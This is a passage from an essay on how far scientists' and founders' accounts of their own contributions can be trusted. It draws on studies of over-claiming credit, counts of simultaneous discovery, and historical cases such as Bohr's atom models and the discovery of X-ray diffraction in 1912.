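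The fourth study came closest to a founder's position, because it relied on memories of real groups. The researchers asked 1,962 members of an online panel to recall a large or a small group they had worked in. Their answers implied that members' claimed shares would total 171 percent in large groups and 141 percent in small ones. The figure for large groups rose to almost 236 percent among people who estimated only their own share. Some of the excess over 100 percent may come from people choosing groups in which they did a lot, since those may be easier to remember.

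The largest collection of scientists' claims comes from applications for two Canadian scholarship schemes. In *Almost Always Unequal*, Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025) analysed 46,910 claims by 5,547 applicants, who had to state their share of every paper on their publication list. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79 percent on average and second authors 49 percent, for a total of 128 percent. On papers with three, the averages were 77, 41 and 37 percent, for a total of 155 percent. These totals are probably higher than the same question would produce among scientists with nothing at stake, because the applicants were ambitious young researchers competing for money and their coauthors were unlikely to see the claims. The totals also combine claims about different papers, since each applicant reported only their own share.

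Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, found that most authors misjudge how much they contributed, whatever their position in the author list. Disputes are correspondingly common. In a survey of 5,575 researchers reported in Physics Today's *Women in science face authorship disputes more often than men*, 53 percent had experienced disagreements over authorship.

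### Contributions that don't add up to 100 percent

The biochemist Daniel Herschlag objected to the arithmetic behind the 2020 study. In *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (Herschlag, 2020), he imagines a laboratory with a new technique working with another that has an important biological question. The finding requires both, so each could truthfully claim that the whole result depended on it, and the two claims would add up to 200 percent. Conversely, if either laboratory could have produced the finding alone, removing one would change nothing, even though both did real work.

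The surveys measure shares of a finished product made by a known list of people, which limits what we can conclude from them about founders. A field has no author list, and several of its founders can each truthfully say that it would not exist without them. So it would be a mistake to use the 155 percent from Canada to cut every founder's claim about growth by a third.

Schroeder describes some experiments that are closer to the founder's question. Teams searched for words in a puzzle, and some had a manager who was supposed to coordinate them and shout encouragement. Participants then estimated how many words their team would have found without them. The managers thought their teams would have done significantly worse, but teams with a passive observer instead of a manager found about as many words. When managers could also search for words, their estimates were more accurate.

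By the time a field takes off, much of a founder's influence on it resembles that of these managers. She gives talks, advises newcomers and encourages people who might have done the work anyway. She can probably judge what her own experiments contributed better than how much her example helped others. But the managers had only just met their teams, and some had orders to do little, whereas a founder may have trained half the people in her field.

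### Attention and self-interest

Caruso and colleagues give two explanations for over-claiming, and each calls for a different remedy. The first is egocentric attention. People are always present for their own work but miss much of other people's, so they notice and remember more of their own. This explains why spouses also over-claim blame, and why considering others first helps. In the MBA study, students over-claimed less after simply listing the names of their group members before rating themselves. They had not given anyone else a percentage, so they weren't just trimming their claims to keep the total under 100.

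An interviewer can use the same method by asking a founder who else was working on the problem, and what each of them did, before asking how important the founder was. But this does not address the second cause of over-claiming, which is that people want credit or gain something by claiming it. Thinking about her rivals will not make a founder more accurate if she already knows exactly what they did and has a reason to leave it out.

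Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023), in *Borrowed Plumes*, measured honest misjudgement and deliberate exaggeration separately. Pairs of strangers online took turns moving the tiles of a sliding puzzle while a computer recorded which moves helped. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people claimed 55 percent of the work on average, about 6 points too much. When the bonus rose with the size of the claim, the average was 67 percent. When a larger claim also took money from the partner, the average was 58 percent. A bonus of at most about 50 British pence therefore added nearly 12 points when the partner lost nothing, twice as much as the honest error. If founders are at all similar, they will exaggerate more when no particular colleague loses by it, as when they say their group "started the field".

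People sometimes overestimate their own share in good faith even when they have to consider everyone else's. Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, had teams of three solve a riddle in an online chat and paid them to divide the credit accurately. Each member had to split 100 percent among all three, with the chat transcript on the screen. Members gave themselves 51 percent on average, while outsiders who read the same transcript gave them 33. Teams that answered three days later over-claimed by about as much. In teams that could discuss their contributions first and knew that their teammates would see the answers, the gap between members' and outsiders' estimates fell from 18 points to about 13.

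Even so, only 36 percent of members of the first teams ranked themselves too high within their team. Founders may therefore give better answers when asked who contributed most than when asked how much each person contributed.

Self-flattery also affects how researchers see their own conduct. *Researchers overestimate their own honesty, finds study* (Rosund, 2024) reports on a survey of about 10,900 researchers in Sweden. On average, they thought they followed good research practice better than their colleagues, and that their field followed it better than other fields. Founders who say that their group was the one that cared about safety may be making the same comparison in good faith. Their claim is harder to correct than one about workload, because nobody can measure how much other groups cared.

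### Why scientists want to have been first

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that disputes over priority come more from how science rewards people than from scientists' characters. Scientists are expected to discover something new and give it away by publishing it. In return, they receive recognition, such as citations, prizes, or having a law named after them. Most of this recognition goes to whoever was first, so even a modest scientist has a reason to claim priority.

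Merton's later lecture *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970) uses Isaac Newton as an example. Newton left at least twelve versions of a defence of his claim to have invented the calculus before Leibniz. As president of the Royal Society, he appointed a committee to judge between them, filled it with his supporters and anonymously wrote the preface to the second published report. In that preface, he quoted the legal principle that nobody is a proper witness for himself.

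If Merton is right, founders' stories should be least reliable about who came first. Founders should tend to date their own idea early, say that their predecessors didn't quite have it, and describe their rivals as followers. They can do this honestly because, as Merton points out, each discoverer knows that he reached the result himself but can't be nearly as sure that his rival did.

Scientists may have become less likely to fight over credit. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, in which two or more people made the same finding independently. The discoverers disputed who deserved credit in 92 percent of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggests that scientists had come to expect others to make the same discoveries.

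His argument applies less to motives, because whether a paper came first doesn't depend on why it was written. But donors, regulators and idealistic recruits do reward good motives. The head of an organisation that raises money for AI safety therefore benefits from being seen to have cared about safety from the start, whereas a professor hoping for a prize has more reason to show that their work came first.

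### When credit turns into blame

These interests can reverse when people come to see a result as harmful. Suppose an engineer develops a way to imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. In 2019 she tells investors that no other laboratory would have attempted it for ten years. By 2025 criminals are using the method to rob pensioners, and she tells a parliamentary committee that three other laboratories were months away from it. Both times she is estimating how soon others would have done the work without her, and she gives the answer that suits her interests at the time.

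A listener should discount the first answer for overstating her importance and the second for understating it. The listener should consider her interest when she speaks, not the interest she had when she did the work. If the committee always assumed that founders exaggerate their influence, it would trust her second answer because it sounds modest. Paul Christiano's low estimate of his own effect on RLHF is hard to judge for the same reason, since some people admire the method and others blame him for it.

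Egocentric attention leads people to overstate their part in bad outcomes too. In one of the word-search experiments, the researchers secretly told managers to harm their own teams, and these managers overestimated the damage they had done. A founder who regrets her work may likewise exaggerate its effect because she remembers her own part best, even though self-interest would lead her to play it down. Self-interest may often be the stronger influence, since earlier studies that Caruso and colleagues cite found that people claim more responsibility for a group's successes than for its failures.

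### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that reduces the speaker's credit or reputation. Self-serving motives can't easily explain it, so it deserves more trust than a statement that benefits the speaker. For example, if the director of a safety organisation says she took up interpretability because she liked the puzzles, she weakens a story that helps her raise money.

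It's often hard to tell whether speakers give anything up by being modest, because modesty can also improve their reputation. When Daniel Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, he began his award address by stressing how much Amos Tversky, who had died and could not share the prize, had contributed to the work. Kahneman had said the same many times before, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he already had the prize, and audiences admire generosity, so he had little to lose by saying it.

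Scientists can also give credit away as a form of attack. Frederick Banting, who shared the 1923 prize in medicine for the discovery of insulin, gave half of his money to a laboratory coworker when he was furious that the other half of the prize had gone to John Macleod, the laboratory's director. Scientists may also claim some credit while admitting defeat. When Otto Hahn beat Bertram Boltwood to the discovery of mesothorium, Boltwood conceded but added that he had been "almost there" himself.

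Schroeder reports that groups often suspect people of dishonesty when they claim too little credit, and dislike them more than those who try to divide it equally. A founder is therefore safest saying that everyone did the work together, but that gives a historian almost no information. An admission is more useful if it is specific, the speaker could have avoided making it, and it disappoints the people whose opinion matters to the speaker at the time.

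People who admit something against their own interest are probably sincere, but they may still be wrong. A founder who now says he never thought about safety in his early years may be making the same mistake as the students on the study skills course, who remembered starting out worse than they really had.

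## Counts of simultaneous discovery

Outsiders can sometimes use cases of multiple discovery to learn what would have happened without a field's founder, which the founder herself can only imagine. If a second, independent team was about to publish the same finding, the first team's reasons for doing the work affected little besides when the result appeared and who got the credit.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, can occasionally measure how many weeks sooner a discovery came because of one team. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, that studied the same pair of linked proteins, apparently without knowing about each other. The Leiden team collected its data seven months earlier, but the Irvine team sent a finished structure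 to the field's shared database a week before Leiden did. The database released Irvine's structure on 19 June 2013 and Leiden's on 21 August. The Leiden team found the arrangement of the proteins "essentially identical" in the two structures. Whatever made the Irvine team choose these proteins therefore gave other biologists the structure nine weeks sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

### Lists of cases

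Sociologists began by collecting cases. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases dating from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and six claimed to have applied electric power to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place, and didn't depend on any one inventor.

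In 1961 Robert Merton, who had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery with Elinor Barber, proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog, mentions his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown even after he died, and other scientists made them again.

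Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of cases can't show how common multiple discovery is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Ogburn and Thomas's list would include about half of all discoveries made between 1420 and 1901 if there were 300 of them, but only one in two thousand if there were 300,000. Historians have also looked for rival claimants mainly to famous discoveries.

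Merton (1963) also admitted, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that historians know which scientists made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A discovery can therefore be called inevitable only if enough capable people are trying to make it, and nobody knows how many are enough. Merton warned that if funders supported only one team per problem to avoid duplication, the solution might not come for some time.

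### Attempts at a rate

To estimate a rate, researchers have to start from all projects, including those without a rival. Warren Hagstrom did this in the spring of 1966 by surveying 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. The more useful figure for estimating a rate is the 1.2 percent who said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the projects were halfway through on average, which makes the risk over a whole project about 2.5 percent. But Hagstrom had to rely on the scientists' own judgment that the other result was the same as theirs.

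Hill and Stein counted simultaneous discoveries from database records instead of relying on researchers' accounts. Journals require structural biologists to deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually for two to six months, and releases it after a year if none does, so it also includes finished projects that were never published. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar molecule before any of them could see a rival's result. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of 67,297 projects. In the published paper, their figure of 2.9 percent is a project's risk of losing such a race, whereas Clancy describes it as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer.

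Painter and colleagues counted words instead of projects. They searched articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms new to the field, which were often a sign that someone had borrowed an idea from another discipline. Of the 3,488 terms that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more realistic, because one author may have written both papers. Two authors can also borrow the same word for different purposes, which would lower the figure further.

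Michaël Bikard's method finds many simultaneous discoveries but doesn't give a usable rate. As he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he looked for pairs of papers that later authors kept citing side by side, on the theory that these authors were crediting both with the same discovery. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million mostly biomedical papers. The number of pairs is less than 0.04 percent of the number of papers, but an unknown number of those papers could never have qualified, because each paper in a pair needed at least five citations and Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both.

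Patent disputes suggest an even lower rate. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office had to decide between applicants who claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets 0.02 percent. This figure leaves out inventors who gave up after learning that someone else had applied. But inventors don't always find out in time. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, notes that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only hours before Elisha Gray, who had also developed a telephone.

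Hill and Stein's figure is the most trustworthy of these, because the database covers nearly every completed project in its field, including those that were beaten to publication. However, structural biologists mostly use the same technique to look for the one right answer, so they probably duplicate each other's work more often than researchers with vaguer questions do.

### From a yearly risk to a twenty-year wait

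Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer had dropped the idea. Suppose that in every year there is the same chance, *p*, that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody does so in the first year is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody does so in two years is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and for *n* years it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2 percent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67 percent. If *p* is 3 percent, it is 54 percent. The result depends heavily on *p*, as these examples show:

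| Yearly chance that somebody else publishes | Chance that nobody has after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.5 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent |
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| 3 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent | 54 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |

If 2 to 3 percent is right, most founders who say their idea would not have appeared for decades without them are correct. Clancy thinks even these percentages may be too high. If a project takes two years, the 2 to 3 percent risk covers both years, so the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years rises to 74 to 82 percent.

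But for proteins, the yearly risk is probably higher than Clancy assumes. Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent covers only the months between deposit and release. If that period lasts four months and the risk stays constant, the risk over a year is about 8 percent, and the chance that nobody publishes in twenty years falls to 17 percent. Hill and Stein also found 1,778 cases in which a team had collected its data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival released one, compared with 979 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure. The teams that had not yet deposited could also have made the discovery if the winner had not existed.

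### Whether the risk stays the same

The formula assumes that *p* doesn't change over the twenty years. Researchers can rarely check this, because anyone able to repeat a discovery usually hears about it and works on something else. But wars have sometimes kept scientists from hearing about each other's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides in the First World War. Before 1914, the closest matches from the later enemy countries were about as similar to an American paper as the closest matches from the United States. During the war, the enemy's papers became less similar each year. If scientists on both sides had been bound to have the same ideas, their work should not have diverged so quickly. However, titles only show what people were working on, and the war itself gave each side new problems.

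The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans neglected. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy adds that the end of this isolation had no obvious large effect on the quality of American mathematics. Perhaps the most important ideas had already spread between the two countries, or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

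These cases show that an idea can go undiscovered for decades even when people are able to find it. We can't tell from them whether *p* usually rises or falls. It should rise when a new technology spreads and more people run into the same problem, and fall when a subject goes out of fashion.

### Promising ideas have more rivals

The formula also treats all ideas as equally likely to attract a second discoverer. Suppose 90 percent of ideas have a yearly chance of 1 percent and the other 10 percent have a chance of 15 percent. The average is 2.4 percent, which is within Clancy's range. But after twenty years, 82 percent of the ideas in the larger group would still be unpublished, compared with 4 percent in the smaller one. The average is therefore little help to a historian studying one famous idea.

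Real ideas do seem to differ in this way. In Hill and Stein's data, projects in a race received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. That alone is weak evidence, since a race may itself draw attention to a protein. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) therefore used measures of how promising each structure looked beforehand. They found that more promising structures attracted more competition and that teams finished them faster. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work received more citations were also more likely to say that somebody had once beaten them to a result.

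Clancy suggests a 10 percent chance each year that somebody else would publish a given important idea. At that rate, somebody probably would within seven years, and the chance that nobody would in twenty is only 12 percent. The 10 percent is illustrative, not measured, but the conclusion is plausible: science would probably reach its main results without any particular person, though many of the details might never appear. Clancy makes an exception for important ideas that didn't look important at the time, since few people were working on them.

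This exception matters for founders, who often say that nobody else cared about their subject when they began. If they are right, their counterfactual claims are more likely to be true. A founder who says that everybody could see how important the subject would become is giving a reason to think that somebody else would have done the work. Both kinds of statement rely on the founder's memory of how the subject looked before it succeeded, and hindsight bias tends to distort such memories.

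Scientists may also misjudge how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them before it was published. The average estimate was 27 percent, but the actual rate was 8.1 percent for a comparable set of projects, with papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Only 9 percent of the biologists they contacted replied, and some may have counted papers that overlapped with theirs without reporting the same structure. Even so, a founder's claim that other laboratories were months away from her result is weak evidence unless she can say which laboratories and what they had done.

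### When two discoveries count as the same

All these counts depend on somebody deciding that two discoveries are the same. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, requires only that the theories or inventions be "similar", which is a matter of degree. For example, five men may have invented the steamboat if the word covers any boat driven by steam, but each may have invented something different if it means a particular arrangement of boiler, engine and paddles. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list for being imprecise about what counts as the same discovery, and Bikard suspects that the criticism discouraged further research.

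Bikard points out that people can have exactly the same idea but reach it by different routes and describe it in different words. He publishes four measures for each pair of papers: how often authors cite them together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Other researchers can then choose their own cut-off for what counts as a multiple.

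Hill and Stein can use a stricter rule because every protein is a chain of chemical building blocks in a known order. They treat two proteins as the same if their chains are at least 50 percent alike. When they required a complete match, they got similar results about the harm of losing a race. They doubt that this approach would work in economics. Several economists may study the effect of a minimum wage on jobs at about the same time, but if they use different methods and settings, the first to publish hasn't necessarily beaten the others to the same discovery.

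Methods in AI are more like these studies than like proteins. A founder can nearly always find some difference between her method and an earlier one, and a critic can make almost any two methods sound alike by describing them vaguely. A counterfactual claim requires only that the other method would have done the same job for the people who later used hers. If those people would have needed years of further work to make it usable, the other team had not really made the same discovery.

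### A second team with a different motive

A second team doesn't always count against the claim that worry about safety produced a method. In the invented case of the engineer who studied road signs in fog, a group in Osaka had already published the same method. If that group was also trying to prevent crashes, the method would have appeared without the engineer, but perhaps not without the worry about safety. Two teams with the same worry are better evidence for its importance than one. If the Osaka group instead wanted clearer pictures of ski slopes for a tourist board, the method would have appeared even if nobody had been thinking about safety.

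The most telling simultaneous discovery for a safety-origin claim is therefore one by an independent team with a different motive. Possible examples include adversarial robustness, where the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy have rival claims, and RLHF, which grew out of earlier work on learning from people's preferences. In each case, the second team's independence has to be checked, because its members may have heard about the first team's work in a talk or used data that safety researchers had released. Their later statements about their motives are no more reliable than a founder's, so a grant proposal from the time is better evidence.

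Failing to find a second team doesn't show that the founder was indispensable. Another group may have been halfway to the same result when her paper appeared, then abandoned the project without leaving a public trace. Hill and Stein could find losing teams that never published only because the field they studied keeps a record of finished structures, and even that record leaves out teams that gave up before depositing one.

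Even a clear case of independent rediscovery is weak evidence that the field would have grown. Merton observed that scientists often ignore a published discovery until someone else makes it again years later. The ski-slope group might have published its method, sent the tourist board its pictures and moved on. The engineer may have been the one who trained students, started a workshop and persuaded car makers to pay for the research. Her counterfactual claim could then still be true of the field, even though it would be false of the method.

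Merton's own subject, multiple discovery, shows how long an idea can go without producing a field. He listed about twenty people who had noticed it and its implications over roughly a century, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein. Yet hardly anybody had studied it systematically when he wrote in 1963.

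## Historians who checked founders' memories against documents

Counts of rediscoveries help to estimate what would have happened without a founder. Historians can also check a founder's account of what did happen against letters, drafts, grant proposals and other dated documents from the time. They have done this for quantum physics, X-ray crystallography and neural networks, and in all three fields some well-known stories did not match the documents.

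### Thomas Kuhn and the quantum physicists

In 1961 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn took charge of a project to record how physicists had developed quantum theory, the physics of atoms and light. *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026) reports that the physicists who had proposed the project thought it urgent because Albert Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Erwin Schrödinger had all died since 1955. By 1964 Kuhn's small team had done over 200 interviews with 100 people and copied a large collection of letters and manuscripts onto microfilm.

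Kuhn had a doctorate in quantum physics and wanted to know how its ideas had developed. He expected inaccurate stories, because he had found scientific biographies unreliable, but he was surprised by how many people told him they couldn't remember. In 1963 he reported to the project's funder, the National Science Foundation, that almost nobody could say much about where new ideas and problems had come from, what difficulties had arisen in developing them, or how other physicists had received them.

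Most of the interviewees were in their seventies or eighties and were recalling events from more than forty years earlier. Kuhn's colleague John Heilbron later called the questions "ridiculously detailed", and few people of any age could say which paper gave them an idea in the spring of a particular year. A confident answer, such as one Niels Bohr gave, is more likely to mislead a historian than an admission of having forgotten.

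In 1913 Bohr published a theory of the atom that explained the Balmer formula, a rule for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. One of Kuhn's team guessed from hints in Bohr's letters and the published paper that he had worked out a detailed quantum version of Ernest Rutherford's atom, in which electrons surround a tiny nucleus, before he saw that the formula mattered. The interviewers asked him about this repeatedly. Bohr called the questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on such models without the formula. Historians later found documents showing that he had done such work.

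Heilbron dates the start of Bohr's work on these models to June 1912 and the theory of the Balmer formula to a few weeks in February 1913. He adds that Bohr published them in the opposite order. The first of the paper's three instalments, the only one people now remember, contains the later theory. Bohr may have remembered the order of his paper instead of the order of his work. A historian who had only the paper could have made the same mistake, even though the paper dates from 1913, because scientists arrange papers for their readers and not in the order they did the work.

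Heilbron and Kuhn thought that such memory errors were typical of the people they interviewed. Others besides Bohr could neither recall nor imagine having done work that physicists had since discarded. Bohr probably no longer saw how anyone could have approached the atom without the formula. Vanity is a poor explanation, since he was denying himself credit for eight months of serious research. A founder in another field may just as sincerely forget a failed first project, and with it her reason for starting.

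### What the physicists remembered well

Kuhn's team noticed that people who "stuttered" when explaining where a concept came from could describe the laboratories, institutes and friendships of their youth in lively and often moving detail. The team had not expected this and seldom followed it up.

Potters gives an example from an interview with James Franck in July 1962. Franck and Gustav Hertz had published an experiment in 1914 that physicists came to regard as the first confirmation of Bohr's model of the atom, although the paper did not mention Bohr. Kuhn asked when Franck had first heard of Bohr's theory. Franck said he had read about it in 1916, when he was a soldier lying paralysed in hospital. He was sure he had not known of it when he and Hertz wrote their article, but he could not say whether he had heard of it between then and joining the army. Kuhn went back to asking about Bohr,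 and did not ask how Franck had got a physics paper in hospital or how the war had affected his research.

Founders' claims about motive may describe their surroundings, which Kuhn's physicists did well, or explain where an idea came from, which they did badly. Suppose the engineer who studied road signs in fog says that people in her laboratory talked about crashes every day at lunch, and that these conversations gave her the idea for her method. Her claim that people around her worried about safety deserves more trust than her claim that the worry produced a particular piece of research.

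Funding belongs mostly to the surroundings, so a founder should know who paid her, who turned her down and whether she had to hide her work from her boss. She is less likely to know what persuaded the funder, because that was someone else's decision. Her claims about why the field grew are the least reliable, because they explain why other people took up her work, and Kuhn complained that physicists could not describe how others had received new ideas.

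But Kuhn's team may have overrated the descriptions of laboratory life. They valued these memories because a historian can seldom get such information in any other way, which also meant they had little to check them against. They caught Bohr's mistake because he had left papers about his atom models. If he had misremembered who got along with whom in Copenhagen, they would probably have recorded the error without noticing it.

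### The crystallographers' founding story

In 1969, Paul Forman, who had helped collect documents for Kuhn's project, challenged a more public story, about how X-ray diffraction was discovered. Crystallographers use diffraction to find out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. When X-rays pass through the regular grid of atoms, they reinforce each other in some directions and cancel out in others, which leaves a pattern of spots on a photographic plate. Physicists first saw such a pattern in Munich in 1912, when they did not yet agree that X-rays were waves. In *Disputed discovery*, Eckert (2011) reviews the quarrel over how the discovery happened.

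In the usual story, Max Laue, a theorist at Arnold Sommerfeld's institute, was discussing light in crystals with a doctoral student, Paul Ewald. Laue asked how far apart the particles in a crystal were. Ewald said the distance was tiny compared with the wavelength of light, and Laue realised that a crystal might be a grid with the right spacing for X-rays. Sommerfeld and other senior physicists had doubts. After what Laue called "a certain amount of diplomacy", Sommerfeld's assistant Walter Friedrich and another physicist, Paul Knipping, did the experiment. Laue said in his Nobel lecture that the pattern he had anticipated appeared from the outset on a plate behind the crystal.

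Forman compared this story to the myths tribes tell about their descent from a first ancestor. He argued that crystallographers kept retelling it at anniversaries because it gave them an identity separate from other scientists. Ewald, who had edited the fiftieth-anniversary volume that Forman was attacking, replied the same year, calling Forman's theory "the myth of the myths". He accused Forman of exaggerating statements from the volume and from Laue's lecture to fit a preconceived conclusion, and of forgetting how little anyone knew for certain about X-rays before the experiment.

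Forty years later, Eckert still could not find a letter, diary or manuscript from early 1912 in which Laue explained his idea. But the three experimenters had described their expectations in their first paper, published in 1912. They thought the incoming X-rays would make the crystal's atoms give off X-rays of their own, a kind of fluorescence, and that this secondary radiation would form the pattern. They therefore looked for a crystal containing a fairly heavy metal, and began with copper sulphate because they had a good piece of it.

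The experiment could not have worked in that way. Atoms fluoresce independently of each other, so the waves they give off are out of step and can't form a pattern. The crystal was diffracting the incoming beam and picking out particular wavelengths from it. In his Nobel lecture, Laue explained the choice of copper sulphate by saying that large, regular pieces were easy to obtain. This was true, but he left out the mistaken theory that had made them want a metal.

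If the three men expected fluorescence, which spreads in all directions, they had no reason to put the plate behind the crystal, where the main beam would blacken it. The participants and their acquaintances later disagreed about where they had put it:

| Who gave the account | Where the first plates were | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laue, Nobel lecture | Behind the crystal | The pattern appeared from the outset |
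| Friedrich, 1922 | Parallel to the main beam, out of its way | Only slight blackening |
| Ewald, 1962 | Between the X-ray tube and the crystal | Nothing, so Friedrich and Knipping moved the plate behind the crystal and Knipping insisted on plates all round |
| Abram Ioffe, a physicist who worked with Röntgen at the time, 1962 | Out of the main beam | Nothing for days, until Knipping moved the plate into the beam out of frustration |

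No two of these accounts agree completely. Ewald had left Munich by then and knew about the experiment only from others, and Ioffe's story reads like a polished anecdote. Both men could also have read Friedrich's 1922 account. Still, Laue is probably the one who was wrong, because all three put the first plates somewhere other than behind the crystal, which is what the theory in the 1912 paper would lead one to expect.

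Laue also came to see his idea as more obvious over time. In a preface to his collected works, published in 1961, he called it "so self-evident" that he had never understood why it astonished the experts. But in December 1912 he told an audience in Zurich that he still did not know where the single-wavelength X-rays in the sharp spots came from. That autumn the English physicist Henry Moseley wrote to his mother that the discoverers "entirely failed to understand what it meant". The change is consistent with hindsight bias, though pride could also explain it.

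The 1912 paper supports Forman's claim that the discovery was not the planned test of a correct prediction that crystallographers later described. But the paper can't show that they told this story to hold their profession together. They may have told it because it was short and flattering. Ewald's volume did mention the mistaken theory of fluorescence, although he excused Laue's long attachment to it as a sign of exhaustion after strenuous work. That mention counts against the idea that the volume was meant to protect a myth, because no other fact damaged the myth more. Ewald was right that nobody in early 1912 knew enough about X-rays to make a secure prediction.

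### Who made the experiment happen

The same men also disagreed about who deserved credit for starting the experiment. In 1924 Sommerfeld wrote in a review that the idea had come to Laue in a conversation with Ewald and Sommerfeld. Laue remembered only Ewald being there and asked him to correct Sommerfeld. Ewald passed the complaint on to Sommerfeld, adding that his own "poor historical sense" disqualified him as a witness. He thought, without much conviction, that he and Laue had been alone in Laue's flat.

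Thirty-eight years later, in the anniversary volume, Ewald described a walk with Laue on the way to supper. He named the street they crossed, placed Laue's question at the entrance to a park and gave the conversation almost line by line. This detail is not a reason to prefer the later version, because a witness who was unsure after twelve years is not usually more reliable after fifty, though Ewald may have remembered more once he took time to think about it.

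Friedrich published his recollections in 1922 and 1949, and told the story again in an interview for Kuhn's project in East Berlin on 15 May 1963. *Walter Friedrich unplugged*, by Heaney and Kaliwoda, publishes the interview in English. By then Laue and Knipping had died, so nobody could contradict him or take offence. According to Friedrich, the senior physicists thought that the vibration of the atoms would spoil any pattern, and the experiment was "kind of forbidden". He was busy with Sommerfeld's research during the day, so he suggested to Laue that they do the experiment in the evenings, and they brought in Knipping because he had time.

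Laue had described this differently in a letter to Ewald in 1924. He wrote that in March or April 1912 Friedrich seemed to want to put the experiment off, so he asked Knipping to take it on. Laue hinted, with a line from Schiller's play *Wallenstein*, that Friedrich then joined in because he did not want someone else to have it. Each man remembered himself as the one who overcame the delay. The 1912 paper does not explain why Knipping took part, and Eckert found nothing else from the time that would settle the question.

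Friedrich was more reliable about the institute than about dates. Sommerfeld wrote to the physicist Hendrik Lorentz on 25 February 1912 that he was still waiting for the results of X-ray experiments meant to test his own theory. Friedrich was doing those experiments, so he was right that his days were taken up. Sommerfeld therefore had a practical reason to refuse. He may also have had a good scientific one, since Eckert thinks he would have asked how X-rays from unconnected atoms could form a pattern.

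But Friedrich also told his interviewers that half a year had passed between Laue's idea and the first photograph, and that the idea might go back to 1911. Ewald put the decisive conversation in late January 1912, and Laue put it in February. By 13 May the physicist Peter Debye was writing to Sommerfeld about the discovery. If either Ewald or Laue was right, the discovery came less than four months after the conversation. Friedrich's account also went straight from building the apparatus to the ten-hour exposure that worked. It omitted the disappointing plates he had written about in 1922, much as Bohr's account omitted his early models.

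Friedrich particularly wanted to correct the later story that Laue had worked out the theory and the others had then tested it, when in fact the experiments came first. He had done the experiments, so he gained by saying this, but the 1912 paper and Laue's Zurich lecture both support him. He also said that he would never have tried the experiments without Laue's idea, and admitted that all of them should have known better than to expect fluorescence. He gained nothing from that admission, and it matches the paper, but he co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

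Debye had offered another explanation in his letter of May 1912, telling Sommerfeld that Laue would not have had the idea without Sommerfeld's long interest in X-rays and the resources of the institute. Friedrich thought that the idea would have come to nothing without his own X-ray machine and experience. Both may well be true, since the discovery needed an idea, a machine and somebody who knew how to use it. Debye wrote within weeks of the events, too soon to have forgotten them, but he was Sommerfeld's former assistant and was congratulating him, so he could have been flattering him.

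### The book that was supposed to have ended neural networks

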